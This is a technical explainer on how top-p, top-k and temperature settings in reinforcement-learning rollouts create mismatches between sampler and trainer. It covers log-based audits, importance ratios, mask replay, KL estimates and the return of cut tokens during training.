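1. Print the complete settings of a real training request as the engine receives it, after the software has filled in every default. Include temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p, any penalty for repeated tokens, the length limit and the software versions. Do the same for a validation request, and again after any scheduled change.
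2. For each sampled token, record its ID, its rank, its probability before truncation, and the total probability of the tokens ranked above it. If the engine applies temperature first, calculate these from the distribution after temperature.
3. Compare how often rare tokens appear with how often they would appear without truncation.

The ranks of the sampled tokens are a direct test for top-k, because a sampler with top-k 20 never draws a token ranked below twentieth. The test for top-p is the total probability of the tokens ranked above each sampled token. If the run used top-p 0.95, that total should always be below 0.95.

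Suppose a run samples 10,000 times from the context in the running example. The expected counts are:

| Token | Total probability ranked above it at T = 1 | T = 1, no truncation | T = 0.95, no truncation | T = 1, top-p 0.97 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9,000 | 9,139 | 9,091 | 9,375 |
| B | 0.900 | 600 | 528 | 606 | 625 |
| C | 0.960 | 300 | 255 | 303 | 0 |
| D | 0.990 | 80 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
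| E | 0.998 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The configuration file specifies T = 1 and no truncation, but the log contains 9,360 draws of A, 640 of B and none of C, D or E. Without truncation, those three should have appeared about 400 times in total. The chance of seeing none of them is 0.96^10,000, or about 1 in 10^177, so the engine must be cutting them.

These counts don't identify the exact value of p, because any value above 0.90 and up to 0.96 keeps only A and B. Top-k 2 would also produce these counts. Other contexts can distinguish these possibilities. If top-p is the only truncation rule, the largest total recorded in step 2 will be just below p in a long log. A maximum of 0.9499 suggests top-p 0.95, while an untruncated run will contain some totals close to 1.

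A real run rarely visits the same context 10,000 times, but the same test works across different contexts. At each position, an untruncated sampler has a probability of 1 − Z of drawing a token that top-p would cut, where Z is the probability mass that top-p keeps. The sum of 1 − Z over all positions is the expected number of such tokens. If Z averages 0.99 at top-p 0.95, an untruncated log of 100,000 positions should contain about 1,000 of them. A count near 1,000 suggests that truncation is off, and a count of zero suggests that it is on. A count near 500 may mean that some of the run's servers truncate and others don't.

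If a short log contains no tokens that truncation would have removed, that is only weak evidence that the run used truncation. By the earlier arithmetic for rare behaviors, if truncation would keep 99 percent of the probability on average, an untruncated run needs about 300 positions for a 95 percent chance of including at least one token that would have been removed. If truncation would remove only one millionth of the probability at each position, the run needs about 3 million positions.

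### Errors that can spoil the audit

The recorded probabilities must come from the distribution before truncation, but some engines can return probabilities calculated after it (see the next section). After truncation, the kept tokens' probabilities always add up to 1, so the expected number of cut tokens is zero and even a heavily truncated run passes the check.

The audit also needs the exact tokens the engine drew. If the trainer receives only text and splits it into tokens again, it may split a word differently, and the log will contain tokens the sampler never drew. Some of these will look like improbable draws that top-p should have excluded. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open model for coding and agent work, describes a gateway that avoids this by recording each rollout's token IDs as the engine produces them.

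Many large runs generate rollouts and update the model at the same time, so the weights can change partway through a response. *GLM-5* records every model version that contributed to a response. The audit should score each token with the version that sampled it. Microsoft AI accepted rollouts from a policy up to 40 gradient steps old. Scoring those with the latest weights could make a legitimately sampled token look impossible, because the token may have fallen outside the nucleus since the engine sampled it.

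The counts should come from the engine's log rather than the trainer's batch. When a software failure spoils fewer than half of a group's rollouts, the *GLM-5* system repeats valid ones to fill the gaps. A rare token in a repeated rollout then appears twice in the batch, although the sampler drew it only once. For an agent, the audit should also exclude tool output and prompt-template text, because the sampler didn't choose them.

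Small numerical differences can make an allowed token look like a violation if it is near the cutoff. With top-p 0.95, this happens when the engine calculates a total probability of 0.9499 for the higher-ranked tokens and the audit calculates 0.9501. Ignoring totals within a small margin of p removes most of these false alarms. A total of 0.99 is much harder to explain by numerical differences.

Parts of the audit are still possible after a run ends. Someone with the saved token IDs and the checkpoint that generated them can run the model once over each response and calculate the same ranks and totals. If only the final checkpoint survives, its probabilities may differ too much from those of earlier policies to determine which tokens the sampler excluded early in training.

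## Making the trainer score tokens as the sampler drew them

An engineer who knows how a run sampled its rollouts still has to make the trainer use the same distribution. In the running example with top-p 0.95, the sampler draws B with probability 0.0625, but the policy's full softmax gives B a probability of 0.06. This mismatch comes from the sampling settings, so it would exist even if the sampler and trainer had identical weights and perfect arithmetic.

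### Four ways to compute one ratio

Truncation divides each kept token's probability by the kept mass, Z. Reversing that gives

p(v) = Z × q(v)

where p is the full-vocabulary probability and q the sampler's. The importance ratio divides one probability of the sampled token by another, and a program can calculate each of them over the full vocabulary or over the kept tokens alone. Before the first update, B's ratio can therefore take three different values:

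| Numerator (policy in training) | Denominator (policy taken to have sampled) | Starting ratio for B |
|---|---|---|
| full vocabulary | kept tokens | 0.96, which is Z |
| full vocabulary | full vocabulary | 1 |
| kept tokens | kept tokens | 1 |
| kept tokens | full vocabulary | 1.042, which is 1/Z |

The ratio of 0.96 arises when the trainer takes the denominator from the sampler but computes the numerator over the full vocabulary. The effect on a single token is small, with a gradient 4 percent weaker and clipping limits that are off-center. With ε = 0.2, a rewarded token's probability can rise 25 percent before clipping stops it, while a penalized token's can fall only 17 percent.

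Top-p 0.95 always keeps at least 0.95 of the probability, so the ratio starts at 0.95 or higher. Tighter settings can do more damage because they let the ratio start lower. According to *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), the training framework ROLL samples with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50. If a sampler keeps 0.75 of the probability in some context, the ratio would start at 0.75, below the clipping limit of 0.8. Penalized tokens would then have no gradient from the start, while rewarded tokens would keep theirs.

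The factors also multiply over a response. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the product of the ratios is about 0.00004 if Z averages 0.99 and 0.37 if Z averages 0.999. A method that weights whole responses by this product would give the second response about 8,500 times the weight of the first. Some methods use the geometric mean of the ratios instead, which would be 0.99 for the first response. That is harmless with a clipping range of 0.2, but if the range were narrower than 0.01, every penalized response with this mean would be clipped before the first update.

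Uncorrected truncation also affects filters based on the ratio. DeepSeek drops a rollout with a negative advantage if the average of log(sampler's probability / current probability) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. Truncation would add −log Z to each token's term, where Z is the kept mass. Since −log Z is never negative, this could only move the average toward the threshold. An average kept mass of 0.99 would raise it by about 0.01 even if the policy had not changed.

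### What a ratio of 1 can hide

If the trainer recomputes the denominator over the full vocabulary, the ratio starts at 1 and the log looks healthy. The error is now in the gradient. Taking logarithms of p(y) = Z × q(y) for a sampled token y, and holding the list of kept tokens fixed, gives

gradient of log p(y) = gradient of log q(y) + gradient of log Z

The trainer multiplies this by the advantage. Averaged over the tokens the sampler draws in one context, the update is

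mean of [advantage × gradient of log q(y)] + mean advantage × gradient of log Z

The first term is the correct policy gradient for the distribution that produced the text. The second term comes from the mismatch and disappears only if the mean advantage in that context is zero or Z doesn't change with the weights.

The derivative of log Z with respect to any token v's logit is q(v) − p(v), where q(v) is zero if v was cut. The table shows the effect, in units of the step size, when the sampler draws B and the rollout earns an advantage of +1.

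| Change in logit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored over the full vocabulary | −0.900 | +0.940 | −0.030 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Scored over the kept tokens | −0.9375 | +0.9375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference: gradient of log Z | +0.0375 | +0.0025 | −0.030 | −0.008 | −0.002 |

The extra term is the same whether the sampler draws A or B. With a positive mean advantage, it moves probability from the cut tokens to the kept ones, and with a negative mean it does the opposite.

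GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, and all the rollouts share the prompt, so the extra term cancels at the first token. It cancels exactly only if every rollout has equal weight, which they don't if the objective divides each rollout's loss by its length. After the first token, the rollouts diverge. Take the earlier group of 8, with 2 correct rollouts at +1.73 and 6 wrong ones at −0.58. Suppose both correct rollouts and three wrong ones reach one context, and the other three wrong ones reach another. The mean advantage is +0.35 in the first context and −0.58 in the second, so the trainer pushes the cut tokens down in the first and up in the second, although no rollout sampled them in either.

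At positions where top-p leaves a single token, the extra term is the entire update. The sampler draws that token with probability 1, so log q(y) is zero and its gradient is zero. The full-vocabulary score still produces a gradient, because p(y) may be only 0.96. In the Qwen3-8B data discussed earlier, top-p 0.95 would leave a single token at between half and four fifths of positions. Each of these updates is small, but a long response contains thousands of them.

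Multiplying the gradient by the correct importance ratio hardly helps, because the ratio scales both terms by Z. In the running example, this leaves 96 percent of the unwanted term. *A Sign Law* found experimentally that importance ratios or clipping left 98 percent of the entropy drift after one update and amplified the drift sevenfold over four updates.

The same paper compared three 300-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Over the last 20 steps, entropy was 0.69 without top-p truncation. It was 3.63 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 512, even though that run used importance ratios against the truncated distribution. When the trainer rescaled its probabilities over the kept tokens, entropy was 0.54. Each setting ran only once, but the gap between 3.63 and the other two is large. Entropy may have risen because negative mean advantages raise the probabilities of the cut tokens, and the sampler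 never draws those tokens in that context, so no penalty lowers their probabilities again.

### The support condition

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. For any quantity f, such as the reward of a response y,

Σ p(y) f(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × f(y)

This holds only if q(y) is above zero wherever p(y) × f(y) is not zero. Otherwise, the right-hand side leaves out part of the left. *Stale but Stable*, by Yang and colleagues, includes this support condition among the assumptions of the bound that motivates its method. The bound limits how far a policy update can fall short of the improvement estimated from samples.

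Suppose that every response beginning with C earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The policy's expected reward is 0.03. The reweighted estimate under top-p 0.95 is 0 however many samples the run draws, because every sample begins with A or B and earns 0.

Importance ratios should average 1 over samples from q, but here they average 0.96 because q never samples C, D and E, which hold the remaining 0.04 of the probability. Rescaling the ratios to average 1 would only divide that 0.04 between A and B.

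A trainer can satisfy the condition either by sampling from the full vocabulary or by redefining the policy it is training as one that chooses only among the kept tokens. The second way makes the arithmetic consistent but doesn't recover any response that begins with C.

### Storing the mask and applying it again

DeepSeek introduced the second approach for V3.2 under the name Keep Sampling Mask. The procedure, mask replay, has three steps:

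1. At each position, the sampler saves the list of tokens that survived truncation.
2. The trainer computes logits for the whole vocabulary and sets those of all tokens outside the saved list to minus infinity.
3. The trainer applies the softmax, which gives the excluded tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

B now has a probability of 0.0625 in both the sampler and the trainer, its ratio starts at 1, and the gradient has no log Z term. *A Sign Law* gives another fix, which is to subtract the average gradient under the truncated distribution from each gradient. That average equals the gradient of log Z, so the two fixes produce the same update at the start of a batch. Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning and RL with Promising Tokens, covered earlier, also restrict the trainer to the sampler's tokens.

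Microsoft AI adopted DeepSeek's masking method for MAI-Thinking-1 after finding that training could diverge within a few steps if gradients still flowed through the logits of tokens outside the nucleus. With the mask, the trained policy stayed much closer to the sampling policy. DeepSeek also reports that truncation without the mask destabilizes training. Neither company gives figures comparing training with and without the mask.

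Uncorrected truncation doesn't always ruin a run. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled at top-p 0.95 and trained on full-vocabulary probabilities. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably, and its average response fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 while accuracy rose from 59.0 to 59.9 percent. The run used fresh rollouts at every step and a learning rate a tenth of Microsoft's, and either might explain the difference in outcome. In *A Sign Law*'s survey, 7 of the 55 trainers, reports and recipes that disclosed their sampler had an uncorrected mismatch.

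MAI-Thinking-1 has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens and writes rollouts of up to about 128,000 tokens. A mask with one bit for every vocabulary entry at every position would take 3.2 gigabytes for a rollout of that length. A list of the kept tokens is far smaller. At 4 bytes per token, and assuming an average of 10 kept tokens per position, it would take about 5 megabytes, compared with 0.5 megabytes for the rollout's own token IDs. The average can be much higher than the median because a few very uncertain positions may keep thousands of tokens. Microsoft AI chose p = 0.97 partly because a larger nucleus improved exploration but gave the system more mask data to transfer.

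The saved list comes from the policy that wrote the rollout, which may be many gradient steps old. Suppose updates have changed the five probabilities to A 0.86, B 0.065, C 0.06, D 0.012 and E 0.003. Top-p 0.95 would now keep C. The trainer still uses the old list, so it gives B a probability of 0.065/0.925, or 0.0703, and a ratio of 1.12. A new sampler would draw B with probability 0.066, only 1.06 times as often as before. Replaying the old list therefore measures how B has changed relative to A and leaves out C's new probability. The mismatch grows with the age of the rollout, so there is reason to limit staleness even with a perfect mask.

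The trainer needs the sampler's original list of kept tokens, because a nucleus recomputed from the trainer's current probabilities can exclude a token that was sampled. If A's probability has risen from 0.90 to 0.95, the new nucleus contains only A. A rollout that used B then has a probability of zero and a log-probability of minus infinity.

Some probability ratios remain extreme whatever mask is used. Standard clipping keeps a penalized token's gradient when the token's probability has risen, no matter how far. Microsoft AI found that such cases sometimes caused catastrophic spikes in the gradient, so it capped every ratio at 50.

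Turning truncation off avoids the storage, the replay and the outdated lists. Yang and colleagues did this, and the measured divergence between their trainer and sampler stayed around 0.001. However, the rollouts then include tail tokens again, with the drawbacks discussed earlier.

With mask replay, the trainer optimizes a policy that always samples with truncation, so users who run the model without truncation will get tokens that the trainer never scored in those contexts. Microsoft AI evaluated MAI-Thinking-1 with top-p 0.97, the same value as in training.

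### Temperature in the trainer

A sampling temperature other than 1 creates a mismatch without removing any token. The support condition still holds, so importance ratios can in principle correct the mismatch, but they may be far from 1. The table shows their starting values when the sampler uses temperature T and the trainer computes the numerator at temperature 1, with no truncation.

| Sampling temperature | A | B | C | D | E |
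|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 21 | 54 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| 1.2 | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Clipping these ratios biases the updates. With ε = 0.2 and T = 1.2, the ratios for tokens B to E all start below 0.8. Clipping removes these tokens' gradient when the advantage is negative but not when it is positive, so the trainer can reward rare tokens but not penalize them. At T = 0.6, the ratios for the same tokens start far above 1.2. Clipping then removes the gradient when the advantage is positive, so the trainer can't reward these tokens, and it penalizes them with 5 to 54 times the normal weight.

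If the trainer instead recomputes the denominator at T = 1, the ratio is 1 and again hides the bias. With an advantage of +1 for every rollout, the average change in a token's logit is its tempered probability minus its ordinary one. At T = 0.6 that is about +0.085 for A and −0.049 for B, so cool sampling makes the policy sharper. At T = 1.2 it is −0.059 for A and +0.028 for B, so hot sampling makes the policy flatter.

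Zhao and colleagues tested this with a method that is unusually exposed to the bias, because it trains only on correct responses of at most 3,500 tokens and subtracts no baseline, leaving no negative advantages to offset it. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model worked only at T = 1. At temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, its responses became much too short, and its accuracy declined or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising and training failed to converge.

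A fixed temperature can do this much damage because its effect compounds over rounds of training. If each round made the policy reproduce its tempered samples exactly, with no selection for correct answers, sampling at 1.2 would make the policy flatter every round. After ten rounds, it would behave like the original policy at a temperature of 1.2^10, or about 6.2. Three rounds at 0.6 would instead sharpen it to a temperature of 0.216. The effect is weaker in methods with balanced positive and negative advantages, because part of the push toward the tempered distribution cancels.

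SCOPE-RL, described earlier, uses this bias on purpose. It takes correct rollouts sampled at high temperature and scores them at T = 1, so rewarding them flattens the policy and keeps entropy up.

For ordinary rollouts, the remedy is to divide the trainer's logits by the sampling temperature before the softmax. The ratio then starts at 1 for every token. The gradient becomes

(1[v = y] − p(v; T)) / T

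which also makes it smaller by a factor of T when T is above 1. If the temperature changes from token to token, as in the annealing schedule described earlier, the sampler has to save the value used at each position. When the trainer replays a saved mask, it can apply the temperature before or after the mask, because neither step affects the other.

*Stale but Stable* gives two different rollout temperatures, 0.95 in the description of the experiments and 1.0 in the appendix. If the sampler used 0.95 and the trainer scored tokens at 1.0, B's ratio would have started at 1.14 instead of 1.

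### Which log-probability the engine returns

An inference engine usually returns the log-probability of each sampled token, which the trainer can use for the denominator. But this value may not come from the distribution the engine sampled from. According to the guide to vLLM's V1 engine, vLLM by default returns log-probabilities computed from the model's raw output, before temperature, penalties or truncation. Setting `--logprobs-mode=processed_logprobs` makes it return values computed after all of these steps.

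For B, the raw value is log 0.06, or −2.813, and the processed value is log 0.0625, or −2.773. A trainer that replays the mask but divides by the raw probability gets a ratio of 1.042, as shown in the first table of this section. The error is always in the same direction, so it doesn't average out over a batch.

This happened to PipelineRL, a training library, when its developers moved it from vLLM's older engine to V1. *vLLM V0 to V1* reports that the library was built to use processed values but received raw ones, which shifted the average log-probability of the rollouts. Changing the mode removed the shift, but the training curves still didn't match those from the old engine, so the developers had to look for another cause.

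The sampler audit in the previous section needs raw probabilities, while the importance ratio needs processed ones. At T = 1, the raw log-probability is the processed one plus log Z, so saving log Z with each token allows conversion between them.

Numerical differences remain even when all the settings match. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that vLLM and a separate training program could give very different probabilities with the same model weights. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Their remedy, truncated importance sampling, weights each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities and caps that weight. ("Truncated" refers to the cap, not to top-p.) Taking the denominator from the sampler exposes the optimizer to these differences. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, it raised the variance of the log-ratio from 0.00026 to 0.00032.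 In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a tiny rounding error can change which subnetworks run, so DeepSeek and Microsoft AI save the sampler's choices and repeat them in the trainer. Microsoft AI also uses the same 16-bit number format in both programs.

### Negative KL estimates

Many runs penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p(y)/r(y)) over tokens drawn from the policy, where p and r are the probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Estimating this average from truncated samples can give a negative number, even though the true KL divergence is never negative.

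Suppose the reference model gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.92, 0.07, 0.005, 0.004 and 0.001. The true divergence is +0.032, mostly because the policy makes C six times as likely as the reference does. A sampler with top-p 0.95 never draws C. It draws only A and B, which are less likely under the policy than under the reference, so the divergence estimated from those draws averages −0.030.

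Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the 2024 documentation for its TRL library, warns about negative KL estimates. The trainer subtracts a multiple of the KL estimate from the reward, so a negative estimate raises the reward. The policy can produce negative estimates by spreading out its probability, which makes the tokens that top-k keeps less likely under the policy than under the reference model. This may be easier to learn than the task.

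A minimum response length can have the same effect. While the sampler blocks the end marker, the policy can shift probability to it even though it is never drawn, which lowers the log-probabilities of all the other tokens. The FAQ says the policy makes the end marker less likely, but by the FAQ's own formula that would raise the estimate. The FAQ recommends sampling with no top-k limit, top-p at 1 and no minimum length, and returning to those settings if negative values appear.

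The K3 estimator, which DeepSeek starts from, can remove the warning sign of a negative estimate without removing the error. It uses r/p − log(r/p) − 1 for each token, which is never negative. In this example, its average over the truncated samples is 0.001, about a thirtieth of the true divergence. DeepSeek multiplies it by the importance ratio to remove bias, but that correction also depends on the support condition. Applying the saved mask to both the policy and the reference model makes the comparison consistent, although the result covers only the kept tokens.

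### Checks before a long run

*A Sign Law* notes that several frameworks added corrections only during 2026, so the installed version matters as much as the library's name. The following checks take a single batch:

1. **Compare the ratios before any update.** Load the same weights into both programs and compute every token's ratio. All of them should be 1 apart from rounding. Ratios slightly below 1 at uncertain positions suggest a missing mask, and ratios that depend on how rare the token is suggest a missing temperature.
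2. **Find out where the denominator comes from.** If the trainer recomputes it, ratios of 1 don't rule out a mismatch, and the next two checks are essential.
3. **Add up the trainer's probabilities over the saved list.** With mask replay, the total should be 1 at every position. If it is 0.96 in a context like the running example, the trainer is using the full vocabulary.
4. **Look at the gradient of a cut token's logit.** It should be exactly zero with mask replay.
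5. **Confirm that every sampled token is in its own saved list.** A missing token usually means that the lists are out of step with the text by one position, or that the trainer split the text into tokens again.
6. **Check the engine's log-probability mode.** The trainer needs processed values if it applies the temperature and the mask.
7. **Match the other changes to the logits.** Repetition penalties, banned words and minimum lengths alter the sampling distribution too. Turn them off, or apply them in the trainer.
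8. **Log the KL estimate with its sign.** If it stays below zero over a large batch, look for truncation, a blocked end marker or a temperature mismatch before changing the size of the penalty.
9. **Repeat the first check with old rollouts.** Use rollouts as stale as the run allows, and see how many ratios are already outside the clipping range. If many are, shorten the delay before adding another correction.

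## Whether a behavior that was cut can return during training

While truncation cuts a token in a given context, the model cannot sample it there, so no reward can reinforce it. But every weight update changes the probabilities that the sampler truncates, so the token may pass the cutoff later in training.

### Why zero seems permanent

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove a result in *The Invisible Leash?* that appears to support the claim that a behavior that was cut can never return. They consider an idealized update that makes correct responses more common while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the starting distribution. This update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. If a tenth of the responses are correct and the update raises that share to half, the factor is 5. A response with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero.

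If the starting distribution is a sampler with top-p 0.95, no response that begins with C can gain probability. But the trainer updates the model's weights, and the model still gives C a probability of 0.03. As Wu and colleagues point out, a softmax without a mask never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. The zero comes from the truncation rule, which the sampler reapplies to the new probabilities at every step, so C can be sampled again as soon as A and B total less than 0.95.

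### How C can return without being sampled

Suppose rollouts through A keep scoring badly, and penalties reduce A's probability from 0.90 to 0.85 while the other tokens grow in proportion. B rises to 0.09 and C to 0.045. A and B now total 0.94, so top-p 0.95 keeps C, which is then sampled with probability 0.0457, or about three times in a group of 64. Under this proportional growth, C returns once A falls below 0.875.

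In practice the other tokens' probabilities don't grow in exact proportion, and their growth depends on how the trainer scores tokens. The table shows the effect of penalized draws of A, each with an advantage of −1. It uses a step size of 1, far larger than a real one, to make the changes visible.

| | Full-vocabulary scoring | Mask replay |
|---|---|---|
| Change in A's logit, first penalty | −0.10 | −0.0625 |
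| Change in B's logit | +0.06 | +0.0625 |
| Change in C's logit | +0.03 | 0 |
| C's probability afterward | 0.0336 | 0.0316 |
| Total of A and B afterward | 0.9554 | 0.9579 |
| Penalties needed before top-p 0.95 keeps C | 2 | 4 |

Penalizing A directly raises C's logit under full-vocabulary scoring. Under mask replay, C's logit stays the same, but its probability still rises. A starts out 15 times as likely as B, so lowering A's logit and raising B's by the same amount reduces their combined weight, which gives C a larger share of the total.

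Under full-vocabulary scoring, the log Z term from the previous section pushes directly on C, and this push reverses when A earns a reward. In this example, mask replay brings tokens back more slowly but avoids the error from the log Z term.

Under GRPO, repeated penalties on A usually mean that B gets higher rewards. Suppose that training with mask replay keeps moving probability from A to B while C's logit stays fixed. C enters the nucleus when A has fallen to about 0.85 and B has risen to 0.10. C's probability peaks at 0.059, when A and B are equal. Top-p cuts C again once B reaches about 0.85, so C can be sampled only during the shift from A to B.

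That may be long enough. If the policy spent 50 updates in this range, with one group of 64 rollouts in this context per update, the sampler would draw C at least 120 times. Each draw would get its own advantage, and if C led to better responses than A and B, its logit would start to rise. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), whether a run picks up a new action depends on how many groups have included a success with it, so a brief return without a success would leave C where it was. An engineer can calculate the required number of groups before training, and the same rule worked for different learning rates, optimizers, model sizes and variants of GRPO.

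Under mask replay, a cut token cannot return this way where truncation leaves a single token. Suppose A has probability 0.96, B has 0.03 and C has 0.01. Top-p 0.95 keeps only A, whose gradient is then zero, as the previous section showed. Even if every rollout containing A failed, updates at this position would not lower its probability. With full-vocabulary scoring, each penalty would lower A's logit by 0.04 times the step size, and B could eventually return. By the earlier estimate for Qwen3-8B, at least half of all positions keep only one token.

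The other truncation rules have their own conditions for return. With min-p 0.05, C must reach a twentieth of A's probability, which takes a drop of about 0.41 in A's logit relative to C's. With top-k, a cut token has to overtake one of the kept tokens. If k is 2, C stays out while A falls from 0.90 to 0.85, because it still ranks third. (Raising the sampling temperature can also bring a token back, as described earlier, without any change to the policy.)

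### Training in one context changes others

The calculations so far treat the logits in each context as separate numbers, but a network computes all of them from shared weights. In the last layer of a typical language model, a token's logit is the dot product of the token's own vector and a vector that the network computes from the context. Rewarding a token moves its vector toward the vector of the context in which the sampler drew it. This raises the token's logit in every other context with a similar vector, including contexts where the sampler cuts the token. Updates to earlier layers also change logits in other contexts, in ways that are harder to predict.

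In the earlier coding agent example, "if" has a probability of 0.02 at the agent's first edit, and top-p 0.95 cuts it. At a second edit, the sampler keeps "if" and draws it about 6 percent of the time. Suppose the special case that starts with "if" earns a high score there, and training on those rewards also raises the logit of "if" at the first edit by 0.42. If nothing else changes, its probability at the first edit reaches 0.03 and the more probable tokens total just under 0.95. The sampler will then begin to draw "if" at the first edit too, although no rollout had used it there before.

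In their study of low-probability tokens, Yang and colleagues measured this spillover while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on logic puzzles. In one test, they updated only the tokens with a probability below 0.25. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 still changed, and by more than when they updated only those high-probability tokens. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about the network, the size of the gradient from a single token lies between two limits proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The rarest tokens that remain after truncation therefore have the most influence on the probabilities of other tokens.

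Spillover from updates to other tokens can lower a token's probability as well as raise it. In ordinary GRPO updates, slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens with probability above 0.75 became more likely. For the rest, interference from other tokens was strong enough to cancel the effect of their own rewards. The experiment covered only sampled tokens, so it didn't test whether cut tokens tend to gain or lose probability. But it rules out the assumption that a token's probability stays fixed just because training never updates it directly.

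### Why cuts tend to get deeper

Rewarding the leading tokens makes C harder to recover, because it raises A's probability. The table shows how far A's logit would have to fall to bring C back, assuming the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

| A's probability | Tokens kept by top-p 0.95 | Drop in A's logit needed for C to return | Effect of one penalty on A's logit, full vocabulary | Same, with mask replay |
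|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | A, B | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.0625 |
| 0.95 | A | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.99 | A | 2.65 | −0.01 | 0 |

The distance grows while each penalty gets weaker. With mask replay, once A's probability reaches 0.95, updates at that position stop changing it, and only updates made in other contexts can make the alternatives available again. A few lucky successes for A early in training could have a lasting effect, because later failures at that position would no longer lower its probability.

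Whether entropy falls over a whole run depends on the training method. GRPO lowered entropy at every temperature in the SCOPE-RL experiments, and Peng and colleagues saw many nuclei shrink to one token. Wu and colleagues compared five trained models with their starting models, measuring entropy both for each token and for the final answers to a question, and their results were more mixed.

| Trained model | Token entropy, before → after | Answer entropy, before → after |
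|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

In the last three models, a fixed top-p would probably cut more tokens than it did before training. In ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B, it might cut fewer on average, even though their answers became more alike. Both models used a looser upper clipping limit, which lets the probability of a rewarded rare token rise faster. *Sparse but Critical* varied only this limit, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with upper limits of 1.2 and 1.28. At the positions that training changed most, entropy was higher with the looser limit, and training more often promoted tokens that were initially very improbable.

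An average is also a poor guide to any particular token. An engineer with saved checkpoints can check a token directly by running each checkpoint over the same text and recording the token's probability and the total probability of the tokens ranked above it. If that total drops below p at some checkpoint, top-p sampling no longer excludes the token there.

### Which tokens training promotes

Comparisons of models before and after training suggest that training rarely makes a very unlikely token likely. *Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, DAPO and SimpleRL, on text that the trained models wrote. The next-token distribution was almost unchanged at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. Where the distributions differed noticeably, the trained model's top token was already among the starting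 model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL.

The paper reasonably concludes that training mostly redistributes probability among tokens that were already plausible. But a token in the top three can still fall outside the nucleus. In the running example, C ranks third and top-p 0.95 cuts it. The DAPO run sampled from the full vocabulary, so some of its promotions might have been impossible with truncated rollouts.

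A few changed tokens can account for most of the improvement from training. When the SimpleRL model replaced about 38 tokens per response in the original model's text, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8 percent to over 25 percent, matching the trained model's own accuracy. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's responses removed the gain. Many of these replacements looked reasonable on their own.

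Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, divided a similar gain into parts. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. At each position, they used the trained model's top token if it differed from that of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), and otherwise sampled from the base model. They also tried forcing only the first word, "Alright", which the trained model used habitually.

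| Method | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% |
| Trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

The base and trained models disagreed at about 4 percent of positions, and using the trained model's choices there recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Using the base model's most likely tokens at those positions recovered much less. Power sampling, which sharpens the base model's whole distribution, brought no consistent gain on AIME. The benefit therefore came mainly from choosing different tokens and little from general sharpening.

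The base model would not make these decisions by default, but it might still sample them, since a token that ranks second can have a probability of 0.30. The base model's openings were varied, with 15.6 distinct ones among 16 responses, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. Training had made one opening more likely and many others less likely. If a later run started from the trained model and used top-p 0.95, some of those other openings could disappear from its rollouts entirely.

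### The dispute over new abilities

A larger dispute is whether reinforcement learning ever teaches a model to solve problems that its base model could not. The usual test is Pass@k with a large k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a training run conducted for the paper, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while Pass@256 fell.

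Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this kind of reinforcement learning can achieve. They read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), NVIDIA's ProRL paper argued that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems on which its base model fails even with extensive sampling. Wu and colleagues tested two ProRL models question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second version solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. All the other trained models in their main comparison also lost more questions than they gained.

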